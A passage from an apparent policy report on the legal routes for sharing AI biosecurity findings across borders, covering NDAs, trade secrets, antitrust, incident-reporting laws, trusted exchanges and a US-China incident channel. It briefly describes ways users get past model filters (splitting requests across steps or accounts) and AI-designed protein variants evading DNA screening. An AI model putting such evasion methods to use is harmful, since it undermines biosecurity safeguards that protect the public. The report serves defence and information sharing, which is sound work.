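Anthropic's 2026 privacy policy shows how easy it is to confuse identity checks with nationality checks. The version that took effect in July was published on June 8, four days before the June letter that barred foreign users. ConductAtlas's record of the changes lists identity documents, dates of birth and face templates, but not nationality. HSF Kramer nevertheless wrote that the company had changed its policy to cover citizenship and nationality data, "presumably" to comply with the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude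 users* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the checks were unrelated to the restrictions and applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts.

The timing supports Anthropic's account, although a passport scan would reveal nationality whatever the company's purpose. The policy changed again on September 12, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so anyone relying on it should read the current version.

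These checks would also be a poor way to comply with export rules. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists driver's licences among the accepted documents, but in many US states a licence does not show citizenship. A passport would not show a second citizenship, which also counts under the ITAR. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the July changes covered only consumer accounts, so they would not apply to an institute testing a model through the company's developer platform.

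If an institute checks its own testers' documents, it only needs to tell the developer which testers may see controlled material. The developer may still need names and nationalities for a licence application, but it can keep them separate from the test accounts. It has little reason to collect face scans, and Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting them without proper consent.

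### Preparing the file

1. **Strip it.** Remove every personal detail the recipient does not need, including names in file properties and clues in the text. For pathogen data, remove human sequences. If nothing left identifies a person, the GDPR no longer applies, but the Justice Department's rule and the Stored Communications Act still might.
2. **Pseudonymise the rest.** Replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate place. Skip this step when the recipient has to identify the person, as a DNA company does when checking an order.
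3. **Choose the basis.** Write down the reason for the disclosure and, separately, the rule that permits the transfer abroad. Check whether the file includes suspected offences, genetic data or users' messages. A developer can ask a lawyer to approve a standard warning in advance, so that staff do not have to start this analysis during an emergency.
4. **Log the transfer.** Record what went to whom, when, why and who approved it. Restrict access to the log, since a list of reported users is itself sensitive.
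5. **Set a deletion date.** A supplier can delete a warning once it has checked the order, while police may need to keep it for an investigation. Agree on the date before sending the file, and ask the recipient to confirm the deletion.

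## Trade secrets, competition law and duties to report

The holder of a transcript may be unable to send it even if it needs no export licence and contains no government secrets or personal data. An outside evaluator has usually promised the developer to keep it confidential. Trade secret law also protects some of the developer's information, and competition law limits what rival developers can tell each other. Other laws require developers to report certain events to an authority, but that authority may not be free to share the reports with its counterparts abroad.

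### What evaluators promise

Before a test, the developer normally asks the evaluator to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An NDA can define "confidential information" broadly enough to include the model's existence, its answers and the evaluator's own conclusions. Under such an NDA, an evaluator who warns a foreign institute without permission breaks the contract, even if export law allows the warning. The developer can claim damages, ask a court to forbid further disclosure, or stop working with the evaluator. A small non-profit that depends on access to models probably worries most about losing that access.

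Most NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, but most useful warnings are voluntary. For example, no law requires a Californian evaluator to tell Britain's AISI about a broken filter. Developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to share unpublished details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as Pistillo and Stix recount. But that pledge is also voluntary, so it does not make a disclosure legally required or release an evaluator from a contract.

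Whistleblower laws help only a little. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, and a weak filter on a model may not be a violation of law. California's SB 53 protects developers' safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, but not outside evaluators who report one to the British government. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, but an honest developer with a faulty filter may not have committed any.

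A court might refuse to enforce an NDA that hid a serious public danger. The evaluator would only find out after being sued.

### A clause that allows warnings abroad

The developer and the evaluator can avoid this problem by adding a safety disclosure clause to the NDA before the test. It might read: "The evaluator may disclose a safety finding to any authority named in the schedule, after giving the developer two working days' notice. It may disclose immediately if waiting would endanger life."

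The schedule should name each foreign body, such as AISI or the EU's AI Office, because a developer could argue that "competent authorities" means only regulators with power over it. The clause should say how much detail each body may receive. A developer that would not agree to send transcripts abroad may accept a bare warning followed by a score. The notice period lets the developer correct mistakes and start a fix, but the clause should not let it veto the disclosure. The parties should also decide whether the recipient can pass the finding on, and to whom.

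The developer can waive only its own rights. Question sets may belong to the evaluator or draw on academics' unpublished results, and a biology company that uses a restricted model may have a contract protecting its prompts. The sender must get each owner's permission or remove that owner's material.

### How a developer loses a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US and EU law use almost the same test. Filter rules, elicitation methods, question sets and an unreleased model's scores can all qualify. A dangerous procedure that appears in a transcript is a less obvious case, because the developer does not sell such procedures. The NDA may stop the evaluator from sharing it even if trade secret law does not.

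In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If a developer emails its filter rules to a friendly institute without a confidentiality agreement, and a competitor later obtains them, the developer may be unable to stop the competitor from using them. Marking the email "confidential" gives weaker protection than an agreement the recipient has accepted.

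A developer can share a trade secret with several recipients without losing its legal protection, as long as each one first accepts a duty of confidence. The developer should name the people who may see the information and send only the part they need. A developer can tell AISI that a filter failed without giving up the secrecy of the filter's rules, but publishing the corrected rules would end that secrecy.

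### When rivals compare findings

Competition law matters when a developer shares information with another developer. The main US law, section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the Rule of Reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to it. Courts normally judge exchanges of information under this more lenient rule, but a plaintiff can also use an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

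Sharing technical safety findings carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, issued a policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. A jailbreak that produces biological advice, or the fix for one, is much more like that technical material than like commercial information.

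Release dates and training plans belong in the second category. A developer that knows its rival will release nothing before March has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices. An outside evaluator can reveal this information by accident. For example, another developer that heard about SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra could have guessed roughly when the model would be released. Evaluators who work for several developers should keep their testing schedules confidential too.

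If developers agree not to serve a particular customer, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott. They can instead share the facts about a suspicious user, subject to data protection law, and each decide separately whether to close the account.

| Information shared between rivals | Competition risk | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, safeguard fixes and patterns of misuse | Low | Leave out customers and business plans |
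| Test methods and reporting formats | Low | Let each developer choose whether to use them |
| Scores of released models | Usually low | Publish them if they are safe to publish |
| Scores of unreleased models | Moderate | Give them to an AI security institute, which can issue a warning without naming the model |
| Release dates, training budgets and planned capabilities | High | Do not share them with rivals |
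| A promise to delay a release or limit a capability | Very high | Decide alone, or ask the government to set a rule |

The fourth row is the difficult case because competitors can learn the most about a developer's position from a score shared before release, which is also when a warning is most useful. The institute must therefore not pass the score to the other developers.

### Agreements to delay, and O'Keefe's argument

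In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Christopher Lehane said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both may have been right, since Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development and Lehane was describing talks about safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a plaintiff could describe a coordinated slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

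ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers. If several chief executives say publicly that caution is wise, that does not prove they made an agreement. But defending such a case is expensive, and a successful private plaintiff in a US antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

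Safety is a weak defence to this kind of claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thinks the case arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Developers would have a stronger defence if they could show that their arrangement helps buyers compare products or makes new products possible.

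O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, accepts that an agreement among competitors not to make certain products is usually a boycott and illegal per se. However, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the Rule of Reason to self-regulation by "learned professions", including engineering, when it would have condemned the same conduct by ordinary businesses. If AI engineers count as a learned profession, their agreement not to build AI unsafely might receive the same treatment. O'Keefe claims only that this argument is plausible enough to put to a court, not that the agreement would survive the Rule of Reason.

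The argument fits the 2026 proposals poorly, because AI engineers have no licensing body and the proposed agreements would be between companies that sell competing products. A professional code that barred engineers from releasing a model without biological testing would suit O'Keefe's theory better than a timetable agreed by chief executives. Developers who only want to exchange jailbreaks do not need the theory.

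### Getting reassurance in advance

American enforcers have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

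Most respondents in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. The questions were about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so respondents would presumably worry even less about sharing a fix for a filter.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, leaving a gap, and asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The old guidelines included "antitrust safety zones" for lower-risk cooperation, according to Pillsbury. The Justice Department asked for comments on information sharing, among other topics.

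In the meantime, developers can ask the department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters in July 2026 but four weeks later withdrew one it had given to a shareholder advisory company in 1987. A letter is useful evidence of good faith, but the department can later withdraw it, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

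The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. Courts must apply the Rule of Reason to a qualifying joint research venture, and if its members notify the agencies in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The Act covers the exchange of research information, so a joint project to test biological filters could qualify, but an agreement to delay releases would not count as research.

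### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", which can be much looser than a contract. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough, and that a company which stays in the market is presumed to use what it learned at the meeting. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission takes a similar view of pricing software and does not need to prove a formal agreement. An employee who hears a rival's release date at a safety meeting should object at once, leave if the discussion continues, and tell the company's lawyers.

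EU law has a more explicit defence than US law. Companies can justify a restriction if it improves products or advances technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A safer model could count as an improvement, but the companies have to prove all four conditions are met. British law is very similar.

A case about diesel cars suggests how competition law might treat agreements between AI developers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, including quality standards for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, developers could agree on a common format for reporting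 jailbreaks, but not to avoid building filters that exceed an agreed minimum.

### Duties to report

The developer has less choice when a law requires it to report something. An NDA's exception for legally required disclosures will normally cover the report.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection from public records requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, such as a death or serious harm to health | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The code sets 2 to 15 days, including 10 for a death | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 of the Act, plus exceptions for public security and commercial interests in EU access law |
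| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's records law has exceptions for trade secrets and for records that could endanger life |

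The code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company reporting in New York should request trade secret treatment when it files the report, and check whether the final text of the New York law gives incident reports their own exemption.

Illinois' SB 315 will require developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*. The auditors will be another group of outsiders with access to sensitive findings, so their contracts will also need a safety disclosure clause. Developers should rely on the enacted text for the Illinois deadlines and record-keeping rules for incidents.

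The three incident duties in the table usually do not cover a bad test result. If a model gives an evaluator excellent advice on producing a pathogen and nobody acts on it, no death, injury or release has occurred. This is the kind of finding foreign institutes most want to hear about.

Other duties cover part of the gap. Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including evaluation results, generally by the time they release the model. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. Pistillo and Stix found in 2024 that the law had not yet settled how much developers had to report before release, or in what detail. In California, large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments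 of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

The US federal government has no equivalent. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several bipartisan bills would require incident reports and pre-release tests, according to Tam, but Congress has not passed them.

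### What the authority can pass abroad

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may share it with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they qualify. Article 78 also preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings across borders. So the AI Office could probably tell AISI that a type of safeguard had failed, even if it could not send the report.

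California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and public safety. SB 53 does not list any foreign recipients. CAISI could receive a copy and pass a warning to AISI, but each step takes time. A developer that wants foreign institutes to know about an incident should send them its own version of the report on the same day, after checking the export rules and removing unneeded personal data.

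Whether a document can be withheld depends on which records law covers the agency holding it. The Californian exemption applies only under California's records law, while a copy held by CAISI comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The federal Act exempts confidential commercial information supplied by a company and properly classified information, but it has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of one exemption that agencies had used to withhold sensitive but unclassified records. An unclassified biological procedure written by CAISI's own staff could therefore be harder to withhold than the same procedure in a developer's confidential report. The safest protection is for agencies not to hold procedures they do not need.

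British freedom of information law covers AISI because the institute is part of a government department. The law's exemptions include one for national security and one for information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. When the developer sends AISI a finding, it should therefore record that AISI receives the finding in confidence.

### Liability protection, and the cyber law that stops short of biology

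Companies were also reluctant to share information about cyberattacks, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that the Act authorises companies to share information with the government and with each other. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and the government cannot release the information they submit when someone makes a records request. They also keep any legal privilege in the material, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. APPA, an association of public electricity utilities, says the Act also gives antitrust protection. That protection does not cover price fixing or boycotts.

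The Act has lapsed twice, in autumn 2025 and early 2026. A funding law that President Trump signed on September 3, 2026 extended it only until December 11, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. Anyone relying on the Act after that date will need to check whether Congress has renewed it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would extend it to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

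Even while it is in force, the Act is little help with biological findings. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which concern attacks on information systems, while a transcript about a pathogen describes a danger to people. A developer could argue that a jailbreak counts as an indicator, because the definition includes ways of defeating a security control. But the Act is about the security of computers and their data, and a jailbroken chatbot can give dangerous advice while its computers remain secure. An attempt to steal the model's weights would fit the definition much more clearly.

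The Act would not protect a warning to AISI in any event, because it permits sharing only with the US government and "non-Federal entities", a term that excludes foreign governments.

A biological version would have to name the kinds of finding it covers and the foreign institutes that may receive them. It should protect companies from claims about the act of sharing, such as breach of contract or disclosure of a trade secret, but not from liability for harm their models cause. Otherwise a developer could report a dangerous weakness, leave it unrepaired and use the report as a legal defense. Congress could also make the protection conditional on prompt repair. Congress has repeatedly let the cyber version expire, so an exchange that relied on such a law would still need contracts that work without it.

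## Building a trusted exchange

A developer that must check every body of law before each message will send few messages. A trusted exchange is a standing arrangement in which vetted members share sensitive information under agreed rules, so their lawyers can do much of the legal checking before anyone has a finding to send. The founders must decide who may join, what kind of agreement binds the members, where the information is kept, how members label it and pass it on, and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

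### Who may join

Small exchanges are the easiest to trust. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement covers only its member companies. All six are American, which avoids many questions about foreign recipients, but the deemed export rule still matters because they all employ foreign engineers.

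A Frontier Model Forum brief on biological safeguards gives reasons for a wider membership. A malicious user can sometimes get past a filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts or companies, including some companies outside the Forum. The brief also suggests that developers share intelligence about AI misuse with DNA synthesis companies. When the Forum wrote the brief, some of those companies did not screen orders at all, because no law required them to.

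An exchange can avoid some export problems through its choice of member countries. The international network of AI security institutes began with ten members, and all except Kenya and Singapore belong to the Australia Group or, like the EU, take part in its work. An American developer could therefore send much biological technology to the other participants in the group without a licence, though the rules on military data and on staff from third countries would still apply.

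Whichever countries take part, the exchange should publish its entry criteria. It could ask each applicant who owns it, how it protects its computers, what it would do with the information and whether it will accept audits. Publishing the criteria reduces the competition-law risk, because a developer excluded without a stated reason could claim that its rivals were keeping safety fixes from it. Each member should also name the people who will read the material and confirm which of them may see controlled technology, so that nobody has to check nationalities during a test.

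### Memorandum, contract or treaty

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, agreeing to share information, exchange staff and test models together, without any legal duty to do so. Later that year they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological capabilities, and published reports on both. This is good evidence that a non-binding arrangement can work when both governments and the developer want it to. But AISI had no binding promise to rely on when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from it until American officials had tested them.

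The international network is looser still. In San Francisco in November 2024, its members adopted a mission statement and presented a joint test they had already completed on an openly available Meta model. The test covered general knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to produce made-up facts. Small differences in how the institutes ran the test changed the scores, a useful finding that involved no secrets. In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science, which fairly describes its work. It does not appear to have published any case in which members exchanged a sensitive biological finding.

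A memorandum is quick to sign and settles whom to call and what to send, but it does not change the laws on sending that information. It may not protect a developer's trade secrets either, because that protection requires the recipient to have accepted a duty of confidence.

A **contract** solves that problem, so it is the natural choice for companies and private evaluators. The members can put the safety disclosure clause, the EU's standard clauses on personal data and a ban on discussing release dates in one document, and they can sue a member that breaks it. But a contract cannot authorise an export or declassify a finding, and government institutes may refuse to agree to pay damages or to accept the jurisdiction of another country's courts.

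A **treaty** could oblige governments to share information and to create a licence exception for the exchange. Of the three options, only a treaty would remove export obstacles, and only after each country had changed its own law. Several generations of models could be released before negotiations end. A contract among companies and evaluators, linked to a memorandum among institutes, is the better place to start. Institutes can use their governments' existing security agreements to share classified information.

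### Where the information stays

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Central store | One team can compare reports and spot patterns, under one set of security rules | Uploads and downloads across borders may be exports. The host country's courts and records laws apply. One theft could expose everything |
| Hub that answers queries | Files stay with their owners, and only short answers cross the border | A question can reveal what the asker knows, and many small answers can add up to a dangerous one |
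| Supervised reading room | Nobody takes a copy home, and the holder can end access at any time | Showing a visitor a controlled transcript may still be an export, and visitors remember what they read |

A hub works best for sharing information about safeguard weaknesses. Suppose AISI finds a type of prompt that gets past one developer's filter. It describes the type to the hub, which asks every developer to test its own model and report whether the filter held. AISI learns that the weakness affects three of six models, without anyone sharing a transcript. The hub doesn't have to name the three, so the developers learn little about each other's products.

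A hub depends on companies answering honestly and promptly, but a busy company could reply "no" without checking. The hub's staff could catch some of this by occasionally asking about a weakness they already know the company has.

Most exchanges will probably need several ways to share information. Warnings and fixes can go in a central store, since they are useful to many members and the law usually doesn't restrict sharing them. Transcripts can stay with their owners, with outsiders reading them under supervision. Classified findings need a separate route, such as the fusion centre that Hersman proposes.

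### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

The best-documented example of this kind of sharing is a Microsoft-led project on DNA screening. DNA synthesis companies use software to compare each order with a database of sequences linked to dangerous proteins. This works well when an order resembles a sequence in the database. But AI protein design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, and the new sequence may differ too much from the original for the software to detect it.

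To measure how serious the problem was, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used openly available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening tools (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). According to Microsoft's summary of the study, the tools' performance varied widely and thousands of variants went undetected.

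The researchers and the software makers then wrote and distributed patches. Afterwards, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original protein.

The whole study took place on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many variants would have been dangerous. The 97% is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. The patches also cover only variants of proteins that specialists already worry about. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one outside expert said that predicting new proteins of concern with no known original was a significant future challenge.

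For designing an exchange, how the participants worked together matters as much as the detection rate. The study's 12 authors included people from Microsoft, DNA synthesis companies and makers of competing screening tools. A companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describes the process as a cross-sector effort and explains that synthesis was the place to act because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. All the companies had customers to protect from the same weakness, so each had a reason to contribute.

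IBBIS, a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the study's most sensitive data and software. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive data to working software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants must sign an agreement for that tier, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. The rules allow IBBIS to lift restrictions later and to hand the material to another trusted organisation if it has to close.

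IBBIS checks each request, whereas most exchanges check a member once and then trust it. Researchers can therefore get access even if their university would not have been invited to join an exchange, and a strange request isn't approved just because the requester has a good reputation. But checking each request takes longer, and a DNA company that needs a fix the same day cannot wait for a committee. This approach therefore suits research material better than urgent warnings.

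The tiers determine who should get access, but the committee's approval does not replace an export licence. If any of the withheld material counts as controlled US technology, sending it to Geneva was an export to Switzerland, which belongs to the Australia Group. Each release to someone in a third country could be a further export under both American and Swiss rules. There is also little public evidence about how many people apply or how often the committee refuses them.

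### Labels and onward transfer

An exchange needs labels that people can apply correctly even when they are tired. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The examples below show one reasonable way to apply it to biological findings.

| Label | Who may see the item | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
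| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Transcript with correct dangerous advice |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Methods for bringing out a model's full abilities |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Update that a software maker passes to DNA companies |
| TLP:GREEN | The professional community, but not the public | Warning that a type of filter has failed |
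| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Reporting standard |

A TLP label has no legal force of its own, so the members' contract must make it binding. The labels also don't restrict sharing by nationality. AMBER+STRICT lets an engineer show an item to any colleague who needs it, but showing it to a foreign citizen, even in California, may be an illegal export. The sender should state on a second line whether the item contains controlled technology, which countries' citizens may read it and when to delete it. Labels do not protect a document from a public records request.

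Members who are unsure will tend to choose RED, since nobody gets into trouble for being too careful. The exchange could require a written reason for every RED label and let recipients challenge it.

Forwarding findings outside the exchange causes the most disputes, because the organisation that most needs a finding is often not a member. The sender can prevent many of these by attaching a short version that recipients may forward without asking. To forward anything more detailed, the recipient must ask the sender, who has a fixed time to answer. The members could agree that silence after two working days counts as consent to forward a bare warning. Silence cannot count as an export licence or as a government's permission to pass on its secrets, so this rule should never extend to transcripts.

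### Audit, expulsion and closure

Auditors should be able to see who opened each file and compare that list with the people each member named. The exchange can also vary the wording slightly in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. This fails if the leaker rewrites the text. Auditors who read controlled files need the same permissions as everyone else, which limits who can serve as an auditor.

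If staff suspect a member of leaking information, they should be able to suspend that member at once and investigate afterwards. The other members can then hear the accused member's case and vote on expulsion. Expulsion stops a member from receiving new information but cannot recover what the member already has, which is a strong reason to keep few copies.

The founders should also plan for the exchange's closure. The duty of confidence has to continue after the contract ends, and the members need to know who will take over the central store. Destroying everything would be a mistake, because US rules generally require exporters to keep records of their exports for five years. The members can delete the transcripts and keep the log of who received them.

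### Police channels

Warnings about suspicious users can go through systems that police have run for years. Europol, the EU's police agency, operates a secure messaging network called SIENA. Officers attach handling codes to their messages, and these can bar the recipient from sharing the information or using it in court without permission. Since 2022, EU law has also let Europol receive personal data directly from private companies and work out which countries' police need it. A developer that has banned a dangerous user but doesn't know where they live could therefore send one report to Europol instead of contacting the police in several countries.

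This makes data protection much less of an obstacle inside the EU. A US developer must still comply with the Stored Communications Act before it sends the user's messages, and Europol needs an agreement, an adequacy decision or an exception to forward personal data outside the EU.

INTERPOL connects police in 196 countries through a network called I-24/7. INTERPOL can issue an orange notice about an imminent threat to public safety, or a purple notice describing a method that criminals use. A purple notice could tell police that customers were disguising DNA orders, without naming a suspect or explaining how the orders were disguised. A country can block chosen members from seeing its data, which matters because INTERPOL's members include Russia and Iran. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political and military matters, so it could not deal with a state's weapons programme. A company would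 normally have to share information through its national police.

Both systems carry information about crimes and the people who commit them, so they are poorly suited to sharing test scores. A description of a broken filter could also reach many more officers than need it. Neither organisation appears to have published a case in which its network carried an AI developer's warning about biological risk.

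### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in October 2026 will be an independent, non-profit organisation. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, which reprinted the announcement, it will work closely with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory. OpenAI will give the lab access to its models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised technical support, Google DeepMind plans joint research, and the British company Basecamp Research will provide its own biological models.

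The government says the lab will work with public bodies, universities and companies "in the UK and internationally", but it has not said which foreign partners may join, what they would receive or under what conditions. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that further details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. Testing models for dangerous capabilities remains the job of AISI rather than the lab, and AISI received £120 million more in the same package.

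The lab's independence could complicate sharing. License Exception GOV covers foreign government bodies, and a non-profit may not count as one even if a government funds it. Its staff would also need their own clearances before officials could show them classified American information. Since two of its main suppliers are American, another directive like the one in June could cut off its access to their models overnight. Before it starts work, the lab might ask the developers to add it to their lists of named users.

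Britain has a reason to open the lab to others. According to Reid, the government is trying to act as an "honest broker" for monitoring and regulating AI. It would be more convincing in that role if it published clear terms for foreign laboratories than if it negotiated each request in private.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China could not run an exchange like the ones above, because neither would let the other audit its files, but they have agreed on something much smaller. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel"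 for incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

In November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

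Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Officials were due to work out the channel's details that day, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

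As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or confirmed that anyone has used it. Relations had also worsened. The US tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and on November 30 it warned American companies about the risks of operating in China. Beijing called the warning a smear. The two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami later in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

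Whether the channel will carry biological warnings depends on what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed AI agents breaking into computers, and accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A model that gives a tester good advice on producing a pathogen has caused no harm yet, so a definition based on harm would leave it out, as the incident reporting laws in Europe and California do. The two governments could close this gap by agreeing to report the failure of a widely used biological safeguard, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

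Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so American officials could promise in good faith to warn Beijing of an incident and still not know when one had happened.

If the channel does open for biology, American law would allow it to carry more than its critics might expect:

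| Item sent from the United States | Could it pass? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a type of safeguard has failed | Yes | No technical instructions or classified details |
| Test procedures and reporting formats | Mostly | Leave out sensitive elicitation methods |
| Safeguard fix | Usually | The developer agrees, and the fix does not describe the methods it blocks |
| Identity of a suspicious user | Sometimes | A lawful basis for the disclosure, and a real threat |
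| Transcript with correct advice on a listed pathogen | Not without a licence | BIS would have to judge the risk of helping a weapons programme |
| Classified finding | Normally only as an approved summary | The US has no general agreement with China on protecting secrets |

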